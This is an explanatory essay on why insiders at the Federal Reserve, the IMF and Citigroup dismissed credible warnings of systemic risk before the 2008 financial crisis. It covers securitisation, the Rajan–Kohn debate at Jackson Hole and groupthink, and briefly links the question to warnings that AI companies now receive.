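# Why Insiders Dismiss Credible Warnings of Systemic Risk: The 2008 Financial Crisis and the Lessons for AI

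## The crisis of 2008 and what counts as a dismissed warning

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 began with losses on American home loans and led to frozen credit markets, the failure or rescue of several of the largest US financial firms, and a deep recession. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011), written by a ten-member panel that Congress created to investigate the crisis, reported that more than 26 million Americans were out of work, could not find full-time work or had given up looking. About four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure, another four and a half million were in foreclosure or seriously behind on their mortgage payments, and households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth.

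Several people, most of them working inside central banks, regulators and banks, had described parts of this danger years earlier. The institutions best placed to act on what they said mostly did not. The reasons are still disputed, and the dispute matters outside finance because AI companies and the governments that oversee them now receive warnings of their own.

### How the crisis happened

The crisis started with subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records, usually at higher interest. Many had a "teaser" rate that was low for the first few years and much higher afterwards. A borrower who could not afford the later payments could refinance or sell if the house had gained value. Lenders made $600 billion of subprime loans in 2006, 23.5 percent of all mortgage lending that year, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Graphics*, the charts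 that accompany its report.

Most lenders sold these loans to banks, which pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors bonds paid from the homeowners' monthly payments, a process called securitisation. The banks cut each pool into slices, called tranches, that took losses in a fixed order. In a $100 million pool with a bottom tranche of $20 million, the holders of the bottom tranche absorb the first $20 million of losses, and the holders of the other $80 million lose nothing until losses exceed that amount. Rating agencies, the firms that grade bonds for safety, could therefore give the top tranche their best grade even though every loan in the pool was risky.

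Banks then repackaged the lower-rated tranches of mortgage bonds into new securities called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, according to the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. These too had highly rated slices at the top. The high ratings made sense only if the underlying pools did not all go bad together. If house prices fell in Florida, Nevada and California at once, the lower slices meant to absorb losses would fail at the same time.

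Selling the loans on also weakened the reason to check them. Clayton, a firm that inspected mortgages for the banks buying them, rejected 28 percent of the loans it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007. The banks bought 39 percent of the rejected loans anyway, or about one in nine of all the loans Clayton reviewed.

Credit derivatives spread the exposure further. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on some other asset. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other promises to cover the loss if a bond defaults. Investors were more willing to buy mortgage bonds they could insure, and the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that such contracts "fueled the mortgage securitization pipeline", as quoted at the House Financial Services Committee's hearing on *The Final Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011). The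 buyer of a swap did not have to own the bond. Banks could therefore build synthetic CDOs, which contained swaps on mortgage bonds but no mortgages, so one bad loan could cause losses to several sets of investors. The insurer American International Group (AIG) had a very large exposure to such swaps, and the Commission found that its senior managers did not know the terms of these contracts.

The losses might have meant only a bad year for investors if the firms holding the bonds had been able to absorb them. Capital is the owners' money in a firm, and it takes losses before the firm's lenders do. A firm with $3 of capital behind every $100 of assets is insolvent once those assets lose more than 3 percent of their value. The five big American investment banks had roughly this little capital, and they borrowed much of the rest overnight. In the "repo" market, a firm sells securities and agrees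 to buy them back the next day for slightly more. This is in effect a one-day loan with the securities as collateral, and the lender can decline to renew it any morning. Borrowing had also grown across the financial sector. Financial companies borrowed $13 for every $100 that other companies borrowed in 1978, and $51 in 2007, according to the Commission's figures as reported in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*.

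Then house prices fell. Borrowers whose teaser rates had expired could no longer refinance, defaults rose, and mortgage bonds lost value, including many with the top rating. Firms that lent to banks could not tell which banks held the bad bonds, so it was safest to stop lending to any bank they doubted. Asset-backed commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing against pools of loans, shrank by nearly $400 billion between the summer and the end of 2007. The investment bank Bear Stearns lost $16 billion of its liquid assets in the four days before it collapsed in March 2008. Lehman Brothers failed that September, and the government stepped in to save AIG. Firms that lost their funding had to sell assets, which pushed prices down and made other firms look insolvent. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system will spread in this way until the whole system stops working.

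Who was to blame for the crisis is more disputed than the order of events. The ten commissioners produced three separate opinions. The majority stressed failures of regulation and management, while Peter Wallison, in a dissent, mainly blamed government housing policy. The majority's finding about what officials missed is narrower than many later accounts. Officials had debated whether housing was in a bubble, but in the Commission's view, senior officials did not recognise that the end of the bubble could threaten the entire financial system.

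### Six warnings and what survives of them

Someone could be right about house prices without addressing the banks, or the reverse. Each of the best-known warnings covered only part of the chain.

Four of the warnings are on record from the time. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures market regulator then chaired by Brooksley Born, asked whether derivatives traded outside exchanges needed new rules on matters such as capital and reporting. Borio and White presented *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (2004) in August 2003 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual summer meeting of the world's central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Rajan presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005) at the same meeting two years later. Robert Shiller gave his warning on the radio, in WBUR's *Housing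 Market Crash?* (2005), and in the second edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance*, which Columbia University describes on its page of the same name.

The other two depend more on memory. Edward Gramlich told the Wall Street Journal in June 2007 that he had privately approached Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, about seven years earlier (reprinted in Naked Capitalism, 2007). Greenspan did not recall the conversation but confirmed that he had opposed the idea. Bowen (2010) wrote *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* from memory, without recent access to Citigroup's files, though he attached the email he had sent in November 2007.

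The evidence for how people responded is more uneven. *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005) is a Federal Reserve governor's written reply, delivered at the meeting. *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear* (Balzli and Schiessl, 2009) is a journalists' verdict from after the crash. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *They called him "Mr. Bubble"*, a New York Times writer who agreed with Shiller recalls how he reported the case at the time. CBS News' *Citigroup Exec Warned Chairman of Mortgage Risk* includes the bank's denial of Bowen's account.

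| When | Who | Warned of | To whom | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Brooksley Born, chair of the CFTC | Off-exchange derivatives outgrowing their oversight | Regulators, industry and the public | The Treasury objected publicly the same day |
| About 2000 | Edward Gramlich, Federal Reserve governor | Abusive lending by finance companies that belonged to banking groups | Alan Greenspan, in private | Greenspan opposed the plan and Gramlich let it drop, as Naked Capitalism has it |
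| 2003 | Claudio Borio and William White, Bank for International Settlements | Financial imbalances growing while inflation stayed low | Central bankers | They preferred Greenspan's view, according to Balzli and Schiessl |
| 2005 | Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund | Managers with incentives to take excessive risk | Central bankers | Kohn defended Greenspan's approach |
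| 2005 | Robert Shiller, Yale economist | House prices falling by up to 40 percent in the hottest cities, with bank failures possible | The public | Even a sympathetic reporter added softening caveats, Yale Alumni Magazine recounts |
| 2006–07 | Richard Bowen, a chief underwriter at Citigroup | Defects in 60 percent of the prime mortgages the bank bought through one channel, most of which it resold | Managers, then Robert Rubin of its board | Citigroup told CBS News it had reviewed and corrected the problems |

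These warnings differ a good deal in scope. Bowen worried about losses to Citigroup's shareholders, and the run on short-term funding had already begun when he wrote to Rubin. Born's document was a request for comment. Shiller came closest to describing a chain of failures, in which falling prices would lead to personal bankruptcies, then to bankrupt financial institutions and perhaps a worldwide recession. He was also the only one of the seven who was not an insider, meaning someone inside an institution that creates, supervises or officially assesses the risk.

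### Credible warnings and forms of dismissal

A warning is credible if the person who gave it had relevant knowledge, described a mechanism and offered evidence at the time, whether or not the warning later proved right. A columnist who announced in 2005 that a crash was coming, without saying how, would have been right, but the warning would not have been credible. A careful case that the dollar would collapse would have been credible even though the collapse never came.

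A warning can be credible without being conclusive. Borio and White described how booms in credit and asset prices had preceded banking crises in Japan, the Nordic countries and East Asia, but they wrote that they were not fully testing their thesis, only arguing that it was reasonable and deserved further study. A central banker could have taken the paper seriously and still not known what immediate action to take.

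Dismissal takes three forms. People may argue against a warning, they may say they accept it but not act, or the warning may never reach anyone who could act. Kohn's reply to Rajan is a clear example of the first. If Bowen is right, Citigroup is an example of the second: a committee discussed his findings and formed a special sub-group to examine them, but the bank kept buying the loans and the defective share rose above 80 percent. Gramlich's proposal is an example of both the first and the third, since Greenspan argued against it and the full board never considered it.

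A dismissal can be justified. An institution that answers a credible warning with a better argument has dismissed the warning, but it has also done its job. Dismissals also include cases that the documents don't show, because a person who decides to keep quiet usually leaves no record for investigators to find.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, once one knows it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission listed an "unsustainable rise in housing prices" among the red flags that people in charge had "ignored or discounted". In 2005 anyone could see that prices were rising, but whether the rise was sustainable was still in dispute. The word "unsustainable" can therefore introduce hindsight bias, because that dispute was settled only when prices fell.

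The Commission called the crisis avoidable. Born, who had given one of the warnings, was a member, so she helped judge how others had responded to warnings. That does not make the judgement wrong, but it is a reason to check it against what people wrote before the crisis. Gramlich was gentler with his former colleagues. In the Federal Reserve Board's *Interview with Edward M. Gramlich* (2007), he said that the bank-owned lenders he had wanted to examine "aren't the big problem", because independent companies outside the Fed's reach made more than half the loans, and that senators who blamed the Fed were "off base". His view is also limited, because he was speaking in August 2007, a year before the worst of the crisis.

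A separate difficulty is that these six warnings are famous because something like the feared event took place. People have little reason to remember the false alarms of the same years, meaning warnings of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. Accounts of Shiller's own record differ. WBUR credited him with predicting the 2000 stock market crash a month ahead, while Crossing Wall Street's *Be Warned* objected that he had been bearish since 1996.

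Suppose officials receive 100 equally credible warnings and five come true. An official who dismisses all of them is right 95 times, but a historian who studies only the five will find someone who was wrong every time. Being right 95 times still doesn't show that the official should have dismissed every warning. If acting on a warning costs $1 million and always prevents the harm, and each harm would cost $100 million, then acting on every warning costs $100 million and saves $500 million. If acting on each warning costs $10 million instead, the official would spend $1 billion to save $500 million, and dismissing them all would be better than acting on them all.

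Six warnings that came true cannot by themselves show that insiders judged badly. One would also need to know how many comparable warnings proved wrong and what would have been lost by heeding them all. The cases can show how people behaved before the outcome was known, such as whether they asked to see the evidence or assigned anyone to check it.

There are four competing explanations for why the warnings had so little effect. The first is that insiders shared the same assumptions, so a warning that contradicted those assumptions sounded wrong to nearly everyone who heard it. The second is that careers and pay rewarded people who conformed and punished people who spoke up. The third is that authority was so divided that those who heard a warning could not act on it, or believed they could not. The fourth is that insiders weighed the evidence honestly and reached an estimate that was defensible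 at the time but wrong.

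## The insiders' case that finance had become safer

How much we need these explanations depends on how good the insiders' own reasons were. Honest misjudgement may explain a good deal if officials had a strong case that finance was safe, but if the case was weak, something else must explain why so many capable people accepted it. Some insiders made the case at the Jackson Hole meeting of August 2005, where Rajan gave his warning and they responded immediately.

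The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City had devoted the meeting to Alan Greenspan's eighteen years as chairman of the Federal Reserve, and participants were "universal in their praise" for his record, according to the bank's summary, *The Greenspan Era* (Kahn, 2005). Rajan recalled in Walker's interview *Raghuram Rajan* that he had planned a speech about everything that had gone well in finance, but changed his mind when he began to wonder where all the risk had gone. The Minneapolis Fed later called his speech "a discordant note" in its *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009).

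### Rajan's argument about pay, herding and banks

Rajan began by reminding his audience that households had moved much of their savings from banks into mutual funds, pension funds and similar investments, so investment managers now made choices that bankers used to make. Risk had also become easier to trade. In his speech, *The Greenspan Era* (Rajan, 2005), he showed that credit default swaps had grown from about 5 percent of bank lending to the private sector in 2001 to more than 30 percent in 2004.

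The new managers were paid differently. Bankers in the 1950s earned mostly fixed salaries, faced little competition and knew that depositors might run if their bank looked badly managed, so they had little to gain from a gamble and could lose everything. An investment manager's pay depended on returns and on how much money clients entrusted to the fund. Clients put a lot of money into funds that did well and were slow to leave funds that did badly, so a good year raised a manager's pay more than a bad year lowered it.

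This kind of pay rewards managers for taking tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Rajan's example was a manager who guarantees someone else's debt, collects a fee for it every year and seems to outperform everyone until the borrower defaults. Suppose the guarantee covers $100 million of debt, the fee is $1 million a year, and the true chance of a default is 1.5 percent a year, in which case the whole $100 million is lost. The fund loses $500,000 a year on average. Yet the chance of ten years without a default is about 86 percent, and in that case the fund would report $10 million of profit with no apparent risk. A manager who keeps a fifth of each year's gain would collect $2 million, and would not have to return it if the default came in year eleven.

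Clients also judged managers against their competitors, so it was safer for managers to buy what everyone else was buying. If the shared bet failed, none of them would look worse than the rest, and Rajan remarked that they could blame the general crash and find jobs at other funds. In a boom, many managers might bet that prices would not suddenly fall, each reassured that the others were making the same bet. Low interest rates would make this worse, because institutions that had promised fixed returns would have to take more risk to earn them.

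The wider economy could survive the failure of these bets as long as someone calm had money to lend. Banks had done this in 1998, after a financial crisis in Russia. Investors stopped buying companies' commercial paper and apparently moved their money into bank deposits. The banks then lent that money to companies that could no longer sell commercial paper, through credit lines the companies had already arranged.

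Rajan doubted that banks could always help others through a panic, as they had before. They sold ordinary loans but usually kept the first slice of losses, and they used the capacity this freed for more complicated business, which they could hedge only while markets kept trading. A bank rushing to hedge its own positions in a panic may be unable to help anyone else. In his figures, the earnings of American banks had also become more volatile over twenty years, and a standard measure of how far banks were from default had stayed level or worsened in a number of rich countries.

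In the written paper, Rajan concluded cautiously that these trends "may also create a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". He named no date and asked for more study. Among other remedies, he proposed that top managers invest perhaps 10 percent of their pay in the assets they managed and leave it there until a year after they quit.

### The Greenspan doctrine and the other replies

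Kohn, the Fed governor, gave the fullest defence in *Jackson Hole Conference* (Kohn, 2005). He based it on what he called the Greenspan doctrine, the belief that private interest and new technology generally make people better off in a stable economy. He argued that new instruments made institutions sturdier by letting each one spread its risks and keep only those it wanted. Borrowers no longer depended on a few banks because they could turn to many kinds of lender. Firms also took steps to protect themselves, which Greenspan called "private regulation". Government rules could weaken that discipline by leading people to expect more safety than the rules provided, so he thought a rule should be clearly better than the private discipline it replaced.

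Kohn's most important point was that the world could become riskier without systemic risk increasing. If a pension fund buys a risky bond and loses money, its members are poorer, but the loss may not spread to anyone else. If a bank suffers the same loss, it may cut its lending to businesses that had nothing to do with the bond. Moving risk from banks to pension funds could therefore expose individuals to larger losses and still make the system safer.

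Kohn had evidence that finance had become safer. Output and inflation in industrial economies had varied much less over the previous twenty years, a change economists call the great moderation. Lenders had kept lending in 2001–03 even as share prices fell steeply and defaults rose. Japan's financial sector had caused it more trouble over the previous fifteen years than any other industrial economy had suffered, and Japan still relied on the bank-based model that Rajan seemed to prefer. If herding had become more important, asset prices should have become more volatile, but Kohn saw no clear upward trend in volatility over twenty-five years.

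Kohn also doubted that pay was the problem. Most asset managers worked for institutions that expected to stay in business for a long time and had good reason to stop an employee from gambling with the firm's reputation. Rules on pay could also backfire. After Congress made the tax treatment of some executive pay less favourable in 1993, companies switched to stock options, which many people thought had contributed to the governance problems of the late 1990s.

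Kohn acknowledged that things could still go wrong. He said that people might overestimate the stability of the economy or the power of central banks. In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2020), Rajan remembered Kohn's reply as a commitment to "pick up the pieces" after a collapse. Kohn's text is more guarded. He said that monetary policy might cushion a crisis in markets more easily than one in banks.

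Rajan and Kohn agreed about many of the facts but disagreed about what those facts proved. Rajan had already told the audience that "the absence of volatility does not imply the absence of risk", and simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose one theory puts the chance of a meltdown at 2 percent a year and another puts it at 0.5 percent. The probability of twenty quiet years is about 67 percent under the first theory and 90 percent under the second. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should, after twenty quiet years, be only about 58 percent confident in the second.

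Rajan had also asked whether past shocks had struck "in the right places", since a fall in share prices may do less damage than trouble in credit markets. In the 2020 interview he explained that a pension fund whose shares lose a quarter of their value can wait for them to recover, but a borrower that cannot renew a short-term loan defaults at once and may then cause its own lenders to default.

Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary who was then president of Harvard, was harsher. Walker quotes him calling the paper's premise "slightly Luddite", a reference to the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. *Yet another doomsayer gets his day in the sun* (Leonard, 2009) reports that he also called it "misguided". Summers defended his view by comparing finance with transport. People who once walked nearly everywhere and relied on nobody now rely on machines they do not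 understand and on a few large airports. The worst accidents are far bigger than any in the past, but almost everyone regards the change as an enormous improvement. Summers feared that Rajan's tone would encourage governments to restrict innovations that did much more good than harm.

Summers was right that the size of the worst accident is a poor measure of whether a system has improved. But unlike most plane crashes, one bank's failure can cause others. Hyun Song Shin of the London School of Economics, the paper's other official discussant, made a more fitting comparison to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so much when it opened in 2000 that it had to close. Pedestrians had all adjusted their steps to a slight wobble in the same way, which made it larger. A crowd is very unlikely to fall into step by chance, but it may well do so if the ground moves under everyone at once.

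Others besides Shin supported Rajan. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Fed, defended him against "the unremitting attack he is getting here", according to a Paul Krugman column quoted in Credit Writedowns' *Who is Raghuram Rajan?*. Ian Macfarlane, then governor of Australia's central bank, later told Walker that the bank had liked the speech. Kahn reported that participants disagreed about whether financial markets had become riskier, so opinion was more divided than accounts of Rajan as a lone dissenter suggest.

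Some of the support came from the industry, if Rajan remembered it correctly fifteen years later. He told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that during the coffee break two people from the private sector said to two of the most powerful central bankers in America, "You guys have to stop us." The central bankers replied that the firms could take care of it.

### Four premises and what happened to them

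The view that finance had become safer, common at Jackson Hole and among officials more widely, rested on four beliefs: the economy had become steadier, house prices would not fall nationwide, firms would police themselves, and risk had moved to those able to bear it. In 2005, each belief had some evidence to support it.

The economy really had become steadier, but insiders were wrong to infer that a large shock would not spread. Years without a deep recession also made heavy borrowing look safe, so the calm may have added to the risk.

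Other officials, unlike Kohn, relied on house prices to make their case. Ben Bernanke, who then chaired the President's Council of Economic Advisers, told CNBC in July 2005 that the United States had never had a nationwide decline in house prices. Prices had fallen in the Great Depression, but Bernanke was roughly right about the decades since the Second World War, if one ignores inflation. Texas in the 1980s and California in the early 1990s had suffered bad local slumps while the national average held up. That record was a fair reason to think that a pool of mortgages from many states was safer than a pool from one. But lenders had never relaxed their standards this far across the whole country in those decades, so the record was a poor guide to what would follow if they did. The national average price fell by about a quarter between 2006 and 2012.

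Greenspan did not expect the boom to last. He told the meeting that it would "inevitably simmer down" and warned that "protracted periods of low risk premiums", when investors ask for little extra return for taking risks, had ended badly in the past. He seems to have thought the financial system would cope.

Much of that confidence came from the belief that firms would police themselves. Enron and WorldCom had gone bankrupt in 2001 and 2002 without bringing down any large American bank, which suggested that lenders had kept their exposure within limits. But Kohn's argument works only if employers can see the risks their employees are taking, and Rajan had argued that tail risk is easy to hide. In October 2008 Greenspan told a House committee that he was in "shocked disbelief" that lenders had not protected their own shareholders.

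The belief that risk had moved to those able to bear it did the most damage when it proved false. If it had been true, a fall in house prices would have been much less dangerous. But banks had kept a great deal of the risk. Citigroup disclosed in November 2007 that it had about $43 billion of exposure to the safest-rated slices of subprime CDOs. Rajan had been right that banks kept risk, but he had expected them to keep the slices that took the first losses, and many of the largest write-downs came from the safest-rated slices. AIG's swaps had also concentrated risk from many banks in one company.

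Banks had also promised to take risk back. They set up separate companies that bought long-term assets, including mortgage bonds, and paid for them by selling commercial paper. Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez found in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013) that banks had guaranteed most of this paper, so when investors refused to renew it in 2007, the banks bore most of the losses and outside investors lost little. In *Leveraged Losses* (2008), Shin and three other economists estimated that about half of all mortgage losses would fall on American institutions that operated largely with borrowed money.

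The damage a loss does depends heavily on who takes it. If a bank with $3 of capital and $100 of assets loses $1, it has $2 of capital and $99 of assets left. Unless it can raise new capital, it must sell about $32 of those assets to get back to the same ratio. A pension fund that loses $1 does not have to sell anything. This is how shares could lose several trillion dollars in value after 2000 without a banking crisis, while much smaller losses on mortgages caused one.

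### "This time is different"

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, Rajan's predecessor at the International Monetary Fund, described the general error in their book *This Time Is Different* (2009). They had collected records of government defaults, banking crises, currency crashes and high inflation from 66 countries, and some of the records went back eight centuries. They argued that before many of these crises, people believed that crises happened to others, in other countries and at other times, and that they themselves had better institutions and had learned from past mistakes.

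The reasons for confidence varied with the period. Banks that lent heavily to Latin America in the 1970s cited high prices for the region's commodity exports. Before the Asian crisis of 1997, investors cited the region's high savings, careful budgets and stable exchange rates. In the 2000s, Americans cited a skilled central bank, deep financial markets and new instruments that gave more people access to mortgages. These arguments persuaded people because the strengths were real.

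Reinhart and Rogoff also compared the United States with rich countries in eighteen banking crises since the Second World War. House prices and foreign borrowing had typically risen strongly before those crises, as they did in the United States before 2007. Much of this was visible by 2005, although they published the comparison only in 2008.

Their record is strong evidence that rich countries had not outgrown banking crises. It is weaker evidence about whether any particular claim of improvement is wrong, because the famous examples of "this time is different" reasoning come from the years before a crash. That reasoning holds that past disasters are no guide because the system has changed and is now safe. When such a claim turns out to be true, there is no crash and historians have little reason to write about it.

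### When the claim is sound

Financial systems do sometimes change, so the argument that "this time is different" can be right. More than 9,000 American banks failed in the four years before federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and only nine failed in 1934. Someone who predicted that year that runs by ordinary depositors would become rare was right. Depositors had rushed to withdraw their money because those who came late might get nothing, and insurance removed that reason for the people it covered. It did not protect lenders in the repo and commercial paper markets, where most of the runs of 2007 and 2008 took place.

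The example suggests a standard that outsiders can check. Anyone who claims that past disasters are no guide should name what has changed, show that the change acts on the mechanism that caused those disasters, and say what observation would refute the claim. That observation should be possible before a disaster, while there is still time to act.

The 2005 claim that securitisation had dispersed risk meets part of this standard. Its supporters explained clearly that banks were selling loans they would once have kept and buying protection against defaults on other loans. The growth in credit default swaps showed that this change was large.

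The claim also correctly focused on how loan losses can stop banks from lending. In Japan, banks had made bad loans, taken the losses and become unable to lend normally. Moving such losses out of the banks would prevent this, but only if the new holders could absorb them without a run or a forced sale. Supporters therefore needed to show who held the bonds. Kohn cited results such as steady growth and calm markets, which in 2005 would have looked much the same whether or not the risk had left the banks. Rajan's figures on bank earnings and default risk were more relevant, but they were also indirect.

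Kohn did not say what would refute the claim, but evidence that the largest banks still held the mortgage bonds, or had promised to take them back, would have shown that the risk had not dispersed. Supervisors could have asked each large bank what it held of every tranche, what it had guaranteed and how much it relied on each seller of credit protection. They knew the guarantees existed, because in 2004 American regulators had set the capital that banks needed for many of them at about a tenth of what the same assets would have required on a bank's own books.

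Rajan's warning was open to a similar complaint. He told the meeting that nobody would know whether his worries were serious "until the system has been tested", which gave officials nothing to look for in the meantime. Counting who held the bonds would have tested both his view and Kohn's.

Such a count might have looked reassuring in August 2005. Banks built up many of their largest positions in 2006 and 2007, so supervisors would have had to repeat it. It would be unfair to fault Kohn for not foreseeing those positions, but he treated the dispersal of risk as already known and offered no evidence about where the risk had gone.

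## The view that insiders shared one way of thinking

Many officials besides Kohn treated it as settled that risk had been dispersed. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) told its member countries much the same for years, although Rajan, its own chief economist, had questioned this view in public. One explanation is groupthink, in which a cohesive group does not test the premises its members share. The members can still argue a great deal. They might disagree about whether houses cost too much, for example, while all assuming that banks would survive a fall in prices.

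### The IMF's evaluation of its own warnings

The most detailed case for this explanation is in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works independently of the IMF's managers. Its evaluators studied how the IMF had monitored the world economy and individual countries, mainly from 2004 to 2007. They read internal and public documents, interviewed staff, board members and national officials, and gave most weight to findings that separate sources supported. They asked whether the IMF had identified the weaknesses that made the financial system fragile, and what it had told its members about them. They did not fault it for failing to predict the crisis.

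The method has limits, some of which the IMF Independent Evaluation Office acknowledged. The evaluators openly used hindsight because they wanted to draw lessons rather than assign blame. They discarded unusual views unless they found more evidence for them. That rule is sensible in general but awkward in a study of ignored dissent. William White, who had given an early warning, sat on their advisory group.

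The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF had mentioned many of the relevant risks in its twice-yearly survey of markets, the *Global Financial Stability Report*, but had described them in general terms, without estimating their size, under optimistic headlines. In April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, the IMF wrote that a slower housing market would probably do limited damage to the financial system, because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and securitisation had spread the risk. The IMF also told Germany that its banks needed to innovate more, and remarked that cautious Canadian banks earned less than American ones.

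The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office attributed much of this to groupthink. Most of the IMF's staff were macroeconomists, who study whole economies, and they generally believed that market discipline would keep financial firms out of serious trouble and that rich countries were unlikely to have crises. The office also suspected confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already expects. The IMF expected trouble from America's heavy borrowing abroad, which it thought might end in a collapse of the dollar, but when the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety. In the IMF board's confidential sessions on world markets from 2004 to 2008, oil prices came up as a concern fifteen times, housing eleven times and credit derivatives once.

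The economists' tools had the same gap. Their standard model described how households and firms adjust their plans after an unexpected shock to the economy, but it represented money and asset markets only crudely. In such a model, a fall in house prices could make households spend less, but it could not start a bank run. Olivier Blanchard, who became the IMF's chief economist in 2008, admitted in 2009 that until recently he had thought of financial intermediation, the work that banks do, as "an issue of relatively little importance for economic fluctuations".

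Balance-sheet analysis, a simpler tool that lists what households, banks and governments own and owe, might have served better. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that staff used it too little and sometimes took bubble prices at face value. For example, a family with a $300,000 mortgage on a $400,000 house seems to own $100,000 more than it owes. If the house would sell for only $280,000 after the boom, the family owes $20,000 more than the house is worth.

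In a formal reply published with the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's evaluation, IMF staff objected that groupthink "is as much a description as an explanation". They had a point, because the word explains nothing if it means only that people agreed and were wrong. It becomes an explanation when there is evidence of what kept the group from testing its premises, and the evaluators offered two possible reasons.

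One explanation was that the IMF's units did not share information with each other. Country teams handled the talks with American and British officials, while other staff wrote the stability report. Almost half of the country-department staff who answered a survey said they seldom or never used that report. Comments from other departments usually arrived after a team had settled its view. Rajan's speech had no effect on the IMF's work programme or its main reports. When the IMF Independent Evaluation Office asked why, the most common answer was that staff thought the danger unlikely because they saw financial markets as inherently stable. Others said colleagues had objected to Rajan taking the lead on finance.

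The other possible explanation was fear. Several senior staff told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", while nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. Staff and managers said that the United States had not openly pressed them to change their message. Many censored themselves anyway because they expected managers to side with a large government in any dispute. One said, "you're owned by these governments".

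This testimony supports a career-based explanation at least as well as one based on shared beliefs. The two can also reinforce each other, since an economist who hears no objections in a meeting may reasonably conclude that nobody has any. The political scientist Catherine Weaver argued in Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011) that groupthink is common in international organisations because staff face pressure to keep to the official message, even though they do not all think alike.

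### Contrary views, missing data and other experts

The evidence of internal dissent supports Weaver. In 2005 one IMF department warned that the most damaging bubbles last until almost every institution believes in a "new paradigm", and a board member called the good news "the calm before the storm". A year later, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, most internal reviewers, the IMF's top managers and many board members doubted the stability report's conclusion that financial innovation was making banks more resilient, which was a key premise of the official view.

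In their reply to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, staff said that they had "arguably" considered contrary views but misjudged them when weighing them against the much larger body of mainstream evidence. That would be honest misjudgement. But if staff had weighed Rajan's argument seriously, one would expect a rebuttal, a calculation or a new item in someone's work plan. The evaluators found no follow-up of any kind, either to his argument or to a 2006 paper in which the IMF's own financial experts outlined a systemic crisis and warned that nobody really knew where the transferred risk had gone.

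Staff and evaluators also disagreed about how much missing data contributed to the failure. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that it was a problem but not a core reason. It said staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth, borrowing and household debt, and had warned about poorer countries with worse statistics. It also pointed out that in April 2008 staff estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, without any special access to new data. The argument from the 2008 estimate is weaker than it looks, because by then the fall in the price of mortgage bonds had given everyone information that nobody had in 2006.

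IMF staff replied to the Independent Evaluation Office that they had lacked data on individual banks, on banks' off-balance-sheet exposures and on the links between firms. National supervisors had resisted sharing what they knew, and the United States had refused repeated requests for a full IMF review of its financial system between 2004 and 2007. Staff were right that the missing data mattered, because it could have shown whether securitisation was dispersing risk or concentrating it. Its absence can explain why the IMF gave no confident warning. But the IMF also praised securitisation for spreading risk and was confident that there was little to warn about, even though, without knowing where the risk had gone, it had as little reason to reassure people as to alarm them.

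The staff's strongest objection to the groupthink explanation was that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, also failed to see the crisis coming. If so, the habits of one Washington institution cannot have been the main cause. Staff added that the people the evaluators praised for foresight were also macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, so hiring people from more varied backgrounds might not have helped.

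The wide agreement among experts would be strong evidence that their mistake was reasonable if they had reached their views independently. Suppose three experts are each right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely. If they study the question separately and all agree, the chance that they are right is about 93 percent. If the second and third adopt the first one's answer, the chance is still 70 percent. The IMF was often in the position of the second expert. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF largely relied on the assessments of American, British and euro-area officials on financial matters, and that its views on the American economy typically matched the Federal Reserve's.

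### What the Federal Reserve talked about

That makes the Federal Reserve's own reasoning more important, and it is unusually well documented. After about five years, the Fed releases full transcripts of meetings of its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. The transcripts show what members said before anyone knew the outcome, whereas the IMF's evaluators relied partly on what people remembered after the crash.

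In *Seeing Like the Fed*, the sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) asked why the committee was so slow to recognise the coming collapse. An earlier version, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2014), used the transcripts of its meetings from 2000 to 2008. They ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. A group containing "mortgage", "foreclosure" and "homes", for example, would probably indicate a discussion of housing. This let them see which subjects members discussed most and whether they discussed them together. They checked the results by reading the transcripts closely.

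Committee members spoke mainly in the vocabulary of macroeconomics throughout. They discussed the housing market, subprime loans and the securities that contained those loans as separate subjects. Fligstein and colleagues concluded that the committee never joined these subjects into one account of what was happening, and that it showed surprisingly little awareness of a serious economic meltdown even after Lehman Brothers failed.

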